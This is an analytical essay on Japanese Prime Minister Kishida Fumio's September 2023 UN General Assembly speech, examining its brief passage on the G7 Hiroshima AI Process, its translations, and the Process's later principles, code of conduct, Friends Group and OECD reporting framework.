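# Kishida Fumio's September 2023 speech to the UN General Assembly and the Hiroshima AI Process

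## The occasion, and the Hiroshima AI Process as it stood in September 2023

On the evening of 19 September 2023, Kishida Fumio, the prime minister of Japan, addressed the United Nations General Assembly in New York. His theme was human dignity, which he presented as common ground for states that disagree about much else. He related it to nuclear disarmament, the war in Ukraine, climate change, pandemics and reform of the Security Council. In a short passage on digital technology, he mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, was working on how to govern generative AI. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code on request.

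Kishida started at 9:28 p.m. and spoke for about 20 minutes, according to the official summary, *Address by Prime Minister Kishida at the Seventy-Eighth Session* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). That summary doesn't mention AI, though it has a line on balancing digitalization with human dignity. In the verbatim record, *General Assembly Seventy-eighth session 5th plenary meeting* (United Nations, 2023), the digital passage is one paragraph of five sentences, one of which is about AI. Kishida spoke in Japanese, with English interpretation from his own delegation, and was the last speaker at a meeting that had opened at 3:50 p.m.

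### What a speech in the general debate can do

The general debate is the yearly series of speeches in which each UN member state addresses the General Assembly, usually through its president, prime minister or foreign minister. Speakers read prepared texts on subjects of their choice, one after another over several days, with little actual debate. A government can use its speech to set out its position, announce a policy, make a pledge or ask for support. The Assembly does not vote on the speeches, and they place no obligations on other states.

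In rare cases a leader's public statements can bind their country. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had bound itself to end atmospheric nuclear tests through a series of official statements, including one by its foreign minister in the General Assembly. That ruling depended on a clear undertaking about France's own future conduct. In *Address by Prime Minister Kishida at the Seventy-Eighth Session*, Kishida pledged 3 billion yen for research posts on nuclear disarmament, $7.5 billion for global health over 2022–25, and about $9 million to support African Union peacekeepers. On AI he pledged no money or law, and reported only that the G7 had started the Hiroshima AI Process.

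### The G7 presidency and the Security Council seat

Early in the speech, Kishida said he had been listening to the world that year as the leader of a country that held both the G7 presidency and a non-permanent seat on the Security Council.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. It has no charter, no permanent secretariat and no power to make law. It works through joint statements, whose wording every member has to accept. The presidency passes to a different member each year. The government that holds it hosts and chairs the summit and the ministers' meetings and steers the agenda. This gives it a good deal of influence over what the group discusses, but very little over what the members do afterwards. Japan held the presidency until the end of 2023, when Italy took over.

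Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, spoke immediately before Kishida. He argued that the G7 is important for reaching consensus, but that only the UN can fully provide universal representation and sovereign equality. His point was fair, but it was an awkward introduction to a G7 project, since Kishida was about to cite the work of seven countries and the EU to an assembly of 193 states.

The Security Council seat mattered less here. It was one of the Council's ten non-permanent seats, out of fifteen, which carry two-year terms and no veto. Kishida connected the seat with talks between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and connected AI only with the G7. The Council had already taken up AI two months before, in its first open debate on the subject on 18 July 2023. *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* ("International rule-making on AI and the impact of generative AI"), a two-part overview by the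 Japanese analyst 上河辺 for the digital-policy foundation JIPDEC, gives that date.

### How AI came onto Japan's agenda

Japan began proposing international principles for AI well before the current generation of chatbots. In April 2016, during its previous G7 presidency, its minister for internal affairs and communications suggested at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu that they draw up guidelines for AI research and development. The ministry set up an expert conference that October and published draft guidelines "for international discussion" in July 2017.

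In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI with five principles and five pieces of policy advice. In June the G20, which also includes China, India and Russia, agreed on non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Japan chaired the G20 that year and, as 上河辺 recounts, had brought it its own domestic document, the "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI".

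Japan's influence on this is hard to measure because most of the account comes from Japanese sources. The other G7 members endorsed a modest version of it in 2023, when their digital ministers, meeting under a Japanese chair, agreed that the 2016 discussion had "helped pave the way" for the OECD principles. Japan raised AI principles in 2016, 2019 and 2023, each time while chairing a major economic forum.

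Generative AI made the subject urgent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April 2023, before the G7 took up the technology. That visit alone is unlikely to explain the Process, since the G7's digital ministers were due to meet within three weeks and already had AI governance on their agenda.

They met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, with India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests. Most of what the G7 (2023) ministers agreed there about AI concerned older business, such as technical standards and "interoperability", meaning that different countries' frameworks for AI should be able to work together without being identical. One paragraph was new. The ministers saw a need to take stock of generative AI soon, and they planned further G7 discussions that could cover:

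- governance
- intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- disinformation, including manipulation from abroad
- responsible use of the technology

Three weeks later, the leaders gave this plan a name. The G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), issued on 20 May, opens with Ukraine and nuclear disarmament and reaches AI in paragraph 38. There the leaders instructed their ministers to establish "the Hiroshima AI process" for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". The ministers were to do this through a working group, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body that runs practical projects on AI. The possible topics were the five from Takasaki, in the same order.

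AI was not a leading item at the summit, and even reports about AI did not always lead with the Process. Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) began with the leaders' call for technical standards and quoted their concession that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ did quote the mandate, and noted that OpenAI's chief executive had told US lawmakers that same week that regulation was essential.

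The mandate is loose, since the leaders asked in that paragraph for discussions but not for rules. The deadline is also a little unclear. In English, it can apply to the discussions, but in the Japanese government's provisional translation, which 上河辺 quotes, the leaders tell ministers to *create* the Process within the year. Neither reading sets a date for a finished text.

Japanese officials described the aim more ambitiously. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) ("On the Hiroshima AI Process"), an overview from that December, states that the process was launched to consider international rules on generative AI. This was a reasonable ambition for a G7 presidency, but it was also an interpretation of the aim, and the one Kishida presented in New York.

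### From May to September

The ministry set up the working group on 30 May, jointly with Japan's Digital Agency and its economy ministry, and staffed it with the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting. The group met on 31 May and again on 5 July. Between those meetings, on 21 June, the G7's data protection authorities issued a separate statement on generative AI, in which they said that developers and providers must obey existing law.

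Also in June, Japan sent the other members a questionnaire about generative AI and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), published on 7 September, combines the replies with a short history of the technology. Since the questionnaire went to G7 members, it had at most eight respondents, counting the EU. 上河辺 reports that all of them named disinformation and the related manipulation of opinion as a risk, and most named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. A speaker in Canada's parliament later gave the ranking as disinformation, copyright and privacy, followed by bias and discrimination (openparliament.ca).

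There were so few respondents that the results cannot be described much more precisely than "all" or "most". The questionnaire recorded what a handful of governments were worried about in the first half of 2023. It could not measure how common or serious the harms were, and the OECD presented the results as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. That was probably enough, because governments that want to write a joint text need to know which worries they share, and all the respondents were worried about disinformation.

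The digital ministers discussed the report the same day in a one-hour video conference chaired by Matsumoto Takeaki, Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), only the OECD and GPAI joined the G7 members; India and Indonesia, guests in April, were not listed. The ministers promised to consult more widely, including in emerging and developing countries, but nobody from those countries took part in the meeting that settled the outline.

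In their joint statement the G7 (2023) ministers singled out the organizations that develop advanced AI systems. They committed themselves to writing guiding principles for these developers and, on that basis, an international code of conduct, which they ranked among "the most urgent priorities for global society". They did not yet have the principles. They had ten headings which the principles "could include":

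1. safety measures, and attention to risks for society, before release
2. efforts to find and fix vulnerabilities after release
3. public reporting of what a model can do, where it fails and which uses are appropriate
4. responsible sharing of information with governments, civil society, universities and other developers
5. published plans for managing risk, including privacy policies
6. strong security, against insiders as well as outside attackers
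7. watermarks or other means for users to recognize AI-generated content
8. research and investment to reduce risks to society, safety and the environment
9. priority for AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education
10. work on international technical standards, and alignment with them

The list is sensible and very general. It sets no threshold for calling a system "advanced", requires no test before release, and creates no body to check compliance. The ministers also let each jurisdiction apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments or both, so "international rules" overstates what the G7 was drafting. Agreement likely depended on that flexibility, because the EU was then legislating on AI while Japan and the United States relied on guidelines and company pledges.

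Japan's Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023) ("Summary of the ministerial meeting") has the more exact phrase, "interim result". Twelve days later, when Kishida spoke, the work stood like this:

| Part of the work | In hand on 19 September 2023 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and opportunities | A shared list, from the OECD report | Consultation with industry, universities and civil society |
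| Principles for developers | Ten possible headings | A text to put before the leaders |
| Code of conduct for developers | A commitment to write one | The code itself |
| Principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | A commitment to write them | A text, by the end of 2023 |
| Joint projects | A plan, with research on detecting AI-made disinformation as the main example | The projects |

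According to 上河辺, the Japanese government planned to gather outside views at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October, hold a video meeting of G7 leaders in the autumn and bring the ministers together again in November or December. On 19 September there was not yet a text that a government outside the G7 could endorse or a company could follow, so Kishida could offer the Assembly a working group, an outline and a promise of results by the end of the year. The developers' principles and the code were ready by 30 October, when the leaders welcomed both in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023).

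## What the speech said about AI

Kishida reached AI just before the halfway point of his speech. He had already set out his theme of human dignity and urged governments to "start step by step from where we can" in protecting it. He then named four areas for cooperation: peace and disarmament, digitalization, climate change and infectious disease. AI came up under digitalization, in a passage of five sentences. In paraphrase, they run:

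1. The second task is to balance digital progress with human dignity.
2. Digitalization benefits everybody, but it puts privacy and human rights at risk.
3. The world therefore needs a digital ecosystem, and international rules, compatible with human dignity.
4. That is why the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process on generative AI, with trustworthy AI as the goal.
5. Japan will do more to support digitalization in developing countries, with attention to cybersecurity.

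### The texts and the share of AI in them

Kishida spoke in Japanese, so the foreign ministry's Japanese text is the best guide to his wording. The two main English versions are the government's provisional translation and the one in the United Nations record. They are not independent, since the record repeats the provisional translation's misspelling "devasted" in describing the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. UN editors smoothed the English in places, but where the two versions agree, they are little better evidence of what Kishida said than a single translation.

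These texts record what Kishida said, in what order and at what length, but contain no evidence of why he included AI or what anyone did as a result.

The provisional English translation of Kishida's speech has about 2,060 words, excluding headings. The passage on digitalization has 83 words (4%), and the one sentence that mentions AI has 20 (1%). At an even pace over 20 minutes, the passage would take under 50 seconds and the sentence about 12 seconds.

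| Area of cooperation | Words (approx.) | Share of the speech | Japanese money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and disarmament | 510 | 25% | 3 billion yen |
| Digitalization, including AI | 83 | 4% | None |
| Climate and environment | 181 | 9% | None |
| Infectious disease | 122 | 6% | $7.5 billion |

Nearly 400 of the words on peace are about nuclear weapons and nuclear safety. Kishida, who comes from Hiroshima, called nuclear disarmament his lifelong mission.

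The 3 billion yen was worth roughly $20 million at the time, and part of the period covered by the health money had already passed. The table leaves out the peacekeeping money because it belongs to a later part of the speech, on the rule of law. Kishida pledged no money for AI, but this is weak evidence that it was a low priority, since he pledged none for climate either and governments can draft principles with little more than their officials' time. He did not offer to help poorer countries take part in the drafting, which would have cost money.

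### Human dignity as the theme

The phrase "human dignity" occurs 12 times in the provisional English version. Kishida offered it as a "common language" with which the world could overcome "differences in regimes or values". He came closest to defining it when he described a world where vulnerable people can live safely and securely. In Japanese, he equated that world with one that protects human dignity, using the word すなわち ("that is").

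The idea had a history in Japanese diplomacy. Kishida derived it from human security, the view that foreign policy should protect individual people as well as states. In his General Assembly speech a year earlier (The World and Japan Database, 2022), he made three commitments to the UN, the last of which was to efforts based on human security.

Kishida gave digitalization 83 words, fewer than the other areas, but tied it closely to the speech's theme of human dignity. The phrase "human dignity" occurs twice in that passage and never in the parts on climate and disease. AI was therefore a small example of his main argument rather than an unrelated G7 achievement.

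Kishida and his government did not always use AI as an example when they discussed human dignity. On the day of the General Assembly speech, Kishida (2023), in *Statement by Prime Minister Kishida at the SDG Summit*, emphasized human dignity to a meeting on the UN's development goals for 2030. The next day he explained the theme to reporters from three perspectives: global issues, the rule of law, and nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation. The transcript, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Kishida* (2023), does not mention AI.

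A government magazine later reprinted the speech as *A World Caring for Human Dignity* (Government of Japan). Its editors illustrated disarmament, health and climate, but not digitalization, and highlighted dignity and UN reform in their introduction. In a 2024 statement to the Assembly, delivered by Japan's ambassador, Kishida summed up his 2023 message as UN-centred multilateralism and human dignity.

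### From international rules to a G7 process

Kishida started from the claims that digital technology is useful, that it can threaten privacy and human rights, and that some of the rules for it have to be international. Few governments would dispute these claims. He gave no examples of the harms and did not mention disinformation, the most widely shared worry about generative AI among G7 members.

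Kishida described a broad problem and responded with a project that addresses only part of it. Many threats to privacy come from older digital practices, such as tracking people's movements or selling their data, and a process on generative AI would do little about them. Generative AI does raise privacy problems of its own, for instance when developers train models on personal information.

He also moved from rules for the world to a process run by seven countries and the EU. The English text makes this shift less noticeable because it uses "we" in both statements. In "We need", the word presumably means everyone in the hall, but in "we launched" it can only mean the G7. The Japanese text has no "we" in either statement. It describes the rules as necessary and gives no subject for the launch, only a location, the Hiroshima summit.

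Kishida has a reasonable defence. He had just proposed to start where governments could, and eight participants can agree on a text faster than 193. A small group's text can also spread, as the OECD's AI principles did when the G20 drew on them in 2019. On this reading, "that is why" explains the G7's motive without implying that the G7 alone can meet the need. The Japanese connective, このため, fits this reading well because it can mean either "for this reason" or "to this end". The foreign ministry's French version, *Allocution de M. Fumio Kishida, Premier ministre du Japon* (2023), uses *à cette fin*, "to this end".

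If the G7 was only a starting point, though, other states would at some point have to help write the rules or agree to them, and Kishida did not describe how. He did better on health, citing $48 billion in G7 pledges and promising to work with developing countries on fair access to medical supplies in emergencies, building on what the G20 had agreed. The nearest equivalent on AI is his promise to support digitalization in developing countries, which offers them help with technology but no part in making the rules.

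The example also fits the theme awkwardly, because Kishida wanted a common language for states with different regimes and values, but the group behind the example consists entirely of democracies. Human dignity may still be a good basis for wider agreement since, as he pointed out, the idea is already in the UN Charter. But governments that accept the phrase can disagree about what it requires, for example on how far the police may monitor people. Kishida's definition, a world in which vulnerable people are safe, would not settle such disagreements.

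### "Balance" and *ryōritsu*

In the provisional English text, the task is to "take a balance" between digitalization and human dignity. UN editors changed this to "strike a balance". The Japanese word is 両立 (*ryōritsu*), which the online dictionary JapanDict translates as "compatibility, coexistence, standing together".

Kishida used the word 両立 ("compatibility") twice, first describing the task as 両立の実現 ("achieving compatibility") and then calling for rules that are 両立する ("compatible") with dignity. The translators rendered the first as "balance" and the second as "compatible", so English readers cannot see that the rules are meant to achieve the compatibility he named as the task.

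The choice of wording could affect policy. A regulator who balances two goods may accept a loss of privacy for a useful enough service, while one who wants them to be compatible has to look for a way to keep both, and may reject a system that violates dignity however useful it is. The Japanese wording is closer to the second approach and does not suggest a trade-off.

However, Kishida's translators probably used "balance" as a standard equivalent of *ryōritsu*, with no intention of weakening his point, so the word choice doesn't support strong conclusions. The language-learning site TKGJE explains *ryōritsu* as managing two things at once, especially when they seem hard to combine, and lists "balancing" among its meanings. Japanese speakers commonly use it for combining work and child-rearing. The law on childcare leave uses the same word for combining a job with family life, and Japanese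 Law Translation, a database of translated statutes, also translates it as "balance". The English version of the speech also keeps the stricter standard in the sentence about rules.

The foreign ministry's other translations also vary. The Spanish version is titled *Discurso del Primer Ministro Kishida en el 78º Período de Sesiones* and the Arabic version is titled *خطاب رئيس الوزراء كيشيدا في الدورة الـ78 للجمعية العامة للأمم المتحدة* (2023).

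| Version | Digitalization and human dignity | The kind of AI sought |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 両立の実現 (achieving compatibility) | 信頼できる (that can be trusted) |
| Provisional English | "take a balance" | "trustworthy" |
| UN record | "strike a balance" | "trustworthy" |
| French | *concilier* (reconcile) | *responsable* (responsible) |
| Spanish | *encontrar un equilibrio* (find a balance) | *digna de confianza* (worthy of trust) |
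| Arabic | التوازن (balance) | جدير بالثقة (worthy of trust) |

The French version is closest to the Japanese on dignity and furthest from it on AI. "Trustworthy AI" is the usual diplomatic term for systems that are safe, accountable and respectful of rights. "Responsible" puts more emphasis on the conduct of the people who build and use them. Kishida did not define the term, so listeners in any language had to decide for themselves what it meant.

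The Japanese and provisional English texts also differ in the sentence on developing countries. Better cybersecurity is one of the aims of Japan's support in the Japanese, but a condition on how Japan provides that support in the English.

### What Kishida left out

The sentence on AI is only 20 words long, which explains most of its omissions. A few are more informative, because Kishida had the material available or did the equivalent elsewhere in the speech.

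Kishida mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process and said what it was for, but not that it was supposed to produce a text. He did not mention the code of conduct that the G7's ministers had promised twelve days earlier, or their year-end deadline for wider principles.

Kishida also did not invite other states to join the process, comment on it or endorse its results. He asked the Assembly for nothing on AI, although he called on the leaders of nuclear-armed states, among others, to do more for disarmament and pressed for action on Security Council reform. The lack of any request on AI is the most significant omission, given how much his argument depended on rules that reach beyond the G7.

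Kishida proposed no UN rules on AI and gave the UN no role in the G7's work. He did praise the leadership of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and cited *Our Common Agenda*, the 2021 report in which Guterres had proposed a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology. But Kishida did not mention the compact, or the High-Level Advisory Body on AI whose appointment Guterres announced that day. The announcement may have come too late for a prepared speech, but that would not explain why he left out the compact, which Scholz had endorsed at the Assembly minutes before.

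The speech did not mention military AI either, although a quarter of it was about peace and disarmament. Scholz had also suggested talks on common rules for generative AI as a weapon, so the subject was not too obscure for the occasion. But the G7's ministers had not put weapons on their list of possible principles, so the omission was at least consistent with the project Kishida was presenting.

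Kishida treated AI as a matter of privacy, rights and trust. He did not raise extreme risks, such as people losing control of very capable AI systems or using them to cause mass deaths. He mentioned Hiroshima in both the nuclear and the AI passages but did not compare the two technologies.

None of this shows what Kishida or his speechwriters intended. At the press conference the next day, a Jiji Press reporter asked Kishida why he had not mentioned the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had led China to ban Japanese seafood. Kishida replied that he had left it out because the speech focused on cooperation. No reporter asked about AI, so there is no similar explanation for what he left out on that subject.

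## Japan's other official statements, before and after the speech

### The week of the speech

The day before Kishida's speech, Akahori Takeshi, the foreign ministry's senior official for global issues, gave a much fuller account of Japan's AI policy at a side event held alongside the General Assembly's formal business. He was standing in for the foreign minister, Kamikawa Yoko. Japan co-hosted the event, which was about using AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030. The ministry published his remarks as *第78回国連総会サイドイベント「SDGs推進のためのAI」における赤堀毅地球規模課題審議官によるステートメント* ("Statement by Akahori Takeshi at the side event 'AI for promoting the SDGs'").

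Akahori started with the benefits, and took his main example from energy. Wind and solar power depend on the weather, which makes a steady supply hard to guarantee. Japanese power companies, he said, were already combining sensors, weather forecasts and AI to match supply with demand. He then named four risks:

- Biased training data could worsen discrimination by language, ethnicity and gender.
- A few countries or companies could keep the benefits, because data, infrastructure and capital are so unevenly spread.
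- Disinformation could make societies unstable.
- Digital crime could become more sophisticated.

His answer was a "Human-centered AI Society", which Japan was asking other countries to help create. It was based on human dignity, diversity and inclusiveness, and sustainability. Japan had built its domestic "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" on much the same three values in 2019, so Kishida's speechwriters could draw on an existing connection between AI and human dignity. Akahori presented the Hiroshima AI Process as the latest step in Japan's rule-making, after the G20's AI principles. He added that Japan would use the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October to hear from governments, companies, academics and civil society.

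Akahori's speech on AI shows that the government already had a list of risks and at least a partial answer to how people outside the G7 could be heard. Kishida left out both the next evening, presumably because he had only one sentence for AI.

The official summary of Kishida's speech doesn't mention AI. It gives nuclear disarmament its own paragraph, with four numbered points, and digitalization one clause in a paragraph that also covers women and children in conflicts, the harm cutting emissions can do to people, infectious disease, the rule of law and UN reform. The omission of AI is weak evidence about priorities, since almost any one-page summary of a 20-minute speech would leave out a 12-second sentence.

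The press conference on 20 September is better evidence, because Kishida chose the subjects of his opening remarks and had time to develop them. He returned to disarmament, climate change and infectious disease, which were three of the four areas of cooperation in his speech. The only one he dropped was digitalization. The four reporters' questions were about:

- nuclear disarmament, the Security Council veto and the treated water from Fukushima (Jiji Press)
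- Security Council reform (Press Trust of India)
- economic measures and a possible election in Japan (Asahi Shimbun)
- China's influence in Africa (American Television News)

Kishida did mention the Process a day later, in a speech to investors at the Economic Club of New York, which the Government of Japan (2023) reprinted. He promised public support for investment in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and fusion energy, and said that Japan was leading the Hiroshima AI Process. His statement about the Process was 20 words long, the same length as his sentence on AI at the UN. The next 49 words were about his own credentials. He said he was the only G7 leader to have met Sam Altman of OpenAI one-on-one, and probably the only one to have made a generative AI model, which he did at a university lecture during his summer holiday.

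So the Process had become part of a pitch for investment in Japan. Kishida also told the Economic Club about his UN speech, but he described it as a call to return to human dignity and did not connect it with AI. Government editors seem to have made a similar distinction. They added a section on international rules for generative AI to their reprint of the Club remarks, with a photograph of Kishida at the programming lesson, but the digital passage in their reprint of the UN speech has no picture.

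### The Kyoto speech

On 9 October, less than three weeks after his UN speech, Kishida opened a special session on AI at the Internet Governance Forum with a speech devoted to the subject. The forum is a yearly UN-sponsored meeting on internet policy that is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The provisional English text, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan as *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), has about 680 words, roughly eight times as many as the digital passage in the UN speech.

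| Point | UN passage, 19 September | Kyoto speech, 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Digitalization benefits everybody | New drugs and treatments, greater efficiency |
| Risks | Privacy and human rights | Fake images and disinformation |
| What to balance | Digital progress and human dignity | Promotion and regulation of AI |
| Goal | "Trustworthy" AI | "Reliable" AI |
| Texts promised | None | Principles and a code for developers in the autumn, principles for everyone by the end of the year |
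| Part for people outside the G7 | None in making the rules | Consultation, including at the Forum itself |
| Japanese support | Digitalization in developing countries | A domestic package for developing and using AI |
| Technical remedies | None | Tools to confirm who originated a piece of information |

The Government of Japan quotes Kishida's promise in Kyoto of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" generative AI, but the provisional text has "reliable" instead of "trustworthy". The difference is probably just one of translation.

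Kishida described the risks differently in Kyoto than he had in New York. He added disinformation and did not mention human dignity, human rights or privacy. Akahori's remarks show that dignity was part of Japan's AI policy, but Kishida could evidently explain the Process at length without mentioning it.

 

He was also much clearer in Kyoto about what the G7 was producing. According to The Japan Times, he "unveiled a plan" for G7 leaders to hold a video conference and draw up guidelines and a code of conduct. Little of the plan was new, since the G7's ministers had already promised both texts and Japan had already planned the video conference.

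He described the mandate more strongly than the G7 had in May. He said the leaders had instructed their ministers to "deliver the results within this year", while the English communiqué asks only for discussions by the end of the year. He also promised to listen to people beyond the G7 and to lead the making of rules that would benefit "the entire international community, including the Global South". This promise goes further than the UN passage, but it still leaves the G7 to write the rules after hearing from others.

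### The principles, the code and the timetable

Three weeks after Kyoto, on 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed two finished texts for organizations that develop advanced AI systems, the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the code as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It offers developers "voluntary guidance" and covers the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Under the code, developers should follow a risk-based approach, taking more care where the possible harm is greater.

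The code calls for eleven kinds of action. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide to the documents by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy and research group, lists them. The first ten match, in the same order, the ten headings that the G7's ministers had drawn up on 7 September, from finding risks before release to working on technical standards. The eleventh, which is new, covers safeguards for the data that developers feed into their systems.

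This makes it hard to credit the UN speech with any part in the result. The later results followed a timetable that the G7 had set before the speech, so they are not evidence of its effect. Privacy was already one of the G7 members' main worries, which is enough to explain the data safeguards in the eleventh action without Kishida's mention of privacy at the UN.

The G7 leaders promised to review and update both texts, according to the copy of their statement in the official US Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023). They also told their ministers to finish a Comprehensive Policy Framework by the end of the year, draw up a work plan, and consult governments, companies, academics and civil society, including in developing economies (G7, 2023). The request for consultation came in the same statement that welcomed the finished texts so, apart from occasions such as the Kyoto session,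 people in poorer countries could influence later versions and the wider principles more easily than the original code.

The ministers endorsed the framework on 1 December, a month before the deadline. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first AI policy package agreed by the G7's leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. The G7 had moved from a request for discussions to an agreed package in little more than six months, partly because the package placed no obligations on companies.

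### The Friends Group and the company reports

On 2 May 2024, seven months after the UN speech, Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD side event on generative AI (Kishida, 2024, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). He described it as a voluntary framework for countries "supporting the spirit" of the Process. The group began with 49 countries and regions, many of them OECD members.

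Kishida said on the same occasion that the Process had already helped reduce specific risks from generative AI. He gave no evidence for this, and it would have been difficult to find any, because the code was six months old and the G7 did not yet have a system for companies to report whether they were following it.

In a video message to the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, Kishida again presented the Process and the new group, and described the Process and the summit as complementary. He also pointed to steps Japan had taken at home. In February it had founded an AI Safety Institute to work on methods for evaluating AI systems, and in April it had published guidelines for businesses that drew on the results of the Process. These are stronger signs of commitment than further speeches, although businesses could choose how far to follow the guidelines.

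The Friends Group had 57 countries and one region by late October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). By March 2026 the total was 66, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Over the same five months, the Partners' Community, a companion body for companies and other organizations, grew from 26 members to 38.

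Sixty-six is about a third of the UN's membership, so the Process now has support well beyond the G7. But a government can belong to the group without changing a law or checking what its companies do, and members carry out the group's action plan for 2026 "on a voluntary basis". The size of the group is therefore a fair measure of diplomatic reach but weak evidence that AI has become safer.

The reporting framework, which the OECD runs, comes closer to testing the code. Since 7 February 2025, organizations have been able to answer standard questions about how they carry out the code's eleven actions, such as how they assess risks and report incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organization's name. It announced the first batch, from nineteen organizations, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The initial round produced 25 reports in total, according to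 the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Twenty-five organizations is a small number for a worldwide scheme, and they describe their own conduct. But publishing the answers lets outsiders compare them and catch a company that doesn't do what it said it would. The OECD warns that participation is voluntary and does not mean an organization complies with any other framework.

The OECD (2026) launched a revised version on 2 June 2026 and invited organizations to update their reports every year. It will use reports received by 1 September in its next analysis, and it still accepts new ones.

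### Japan's general debate speeches in other years

Kishida's 2022 speech is of limited use for comparison because he gave it two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and eight months before the Process existed. He did not attend the 2024 general debate because he was about to step down, according to The Nation's *Ishiba leaves to attend UN session, meet with Trump*.

Kishida's successor, Ishiba Shigeru, spoke in the general debate in September 2025. *Address by Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru at the Eightieth Session* (Ishiba, 2025) opens with the question of whether the UN was fulfilling its role, and the United Nations summary leads with his criticism of the Security Council and the veto. This is good evidence of his main subject, but not of whether he mentioned AI, because officials also left AI out when they summarized Kishida's speech, which did mention it.

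In September 2026, after addressing the general debate, the new prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, told reporters that she had announced Japan's intention to host an AI summit soon. In July, she had instructed the minister in charge, Onoda Kimi, to start arranging the summit with other countries. Governments have held a series of such summits since the British one in November 2023, most recently in India in February 2026.

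AI was again a small part of the speech. By her own account, Takaichi also covered shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, energy supplies, nuclear weapons, North Korea, climate change, disaster prevention and Security Council reform. Unlike Kishida, she offered the Assembly a specific event, a summit where other governments could discuss AI with Japan. She did not name the Hiroshima AI Process to the reporters, but she described the summit's purpose as 信頼できるAI, "trustworthy AI", the phrase Kishida had used for the goal of the Process in 2023.

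## How governments, the press and observers responded

### News coverage

Kishida gave reporters little reason to write about AI. He spoke late in the evening, after a day of speeches that included Joe Biden's and Volodymyr Zelenskyy's. His most quotable lines were about other subjects, such as funding for disarmament research and an offer to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, without conditions.

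UN News' *Reforms vital to build confidence, Japanese leader tells UN Assembly* opened with Kishida's offer to Kim, then covered Security Council reform. The Associated Press (AP) led with nuclear disarmament in a report that Newsday published as *Japan's Kishida, at UN, tries to get the global nuclear disarmament effort* (2023). The Yomiuri Shimbun, a large Japanese daily, led with Kishida's condemnation of Russia, and The Japan News published the English version as *‘Russia is infringing the rule of law’* (2023). In October, a commentary in Asia Times by Simran Walia, an Indian researcher on Japanese foreign policy, covered most of the speech.

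| Report | Led with | AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN News | North Korea and Security Council reform | Last sentence, without naming the Hiroshima AI Process |
| AP, in Newsday | Nuclear disarmament | Not mentioned |
| Yomiuri Shimbun, in The Japan News | Russia's war in Ukraine | Not mentioned |
| Asia Times (commentary) | Human dignity and nuclear disarmament | Near the end, naming the Process |

The Japan Times began its report with the rules-based international order and the Security Council, then quoted Kishida's call for a "common language". In Japan, The Asahi Shimbun's *Kishida’s UN Speech Citing Nuclear Mission Caters to the US* (2023) criticized the speech and discussed its nuclear theme.

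AP and Yomiuri published short reports about war, nuclear weapons and the Security Council. They left out most of the rest of the speech, including AI, climate change, infectious disease and the $7.5 billion for health. The omission of AI is therefore weak evidence of what the reporters thought of the Hiroshima AI Process.

The two pieces that mentioned AI both credited the work to Japan and left out the G7. UN News wrote of "Japan's efforts towards building trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", which makes a discussion of rules among several governments sound like a national engineering project. Walia named the Process but wrote that Japan had started it. Kishida's English text places the launch at the G7's Hiroshima summit, so the information was available. Without it, readers could not tell that a small group of countries was drafting the rules.

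These outlets covered AI when a speaker made it the subject, as their reports on another speech show. Britain's deputy prime minister addressed the same debate three days after Kishida. *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023) was almost entirely about AI and promoted a safety summit that Britain was to host in November. UN News put AI in its headline, *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, and AP wrote a full story.

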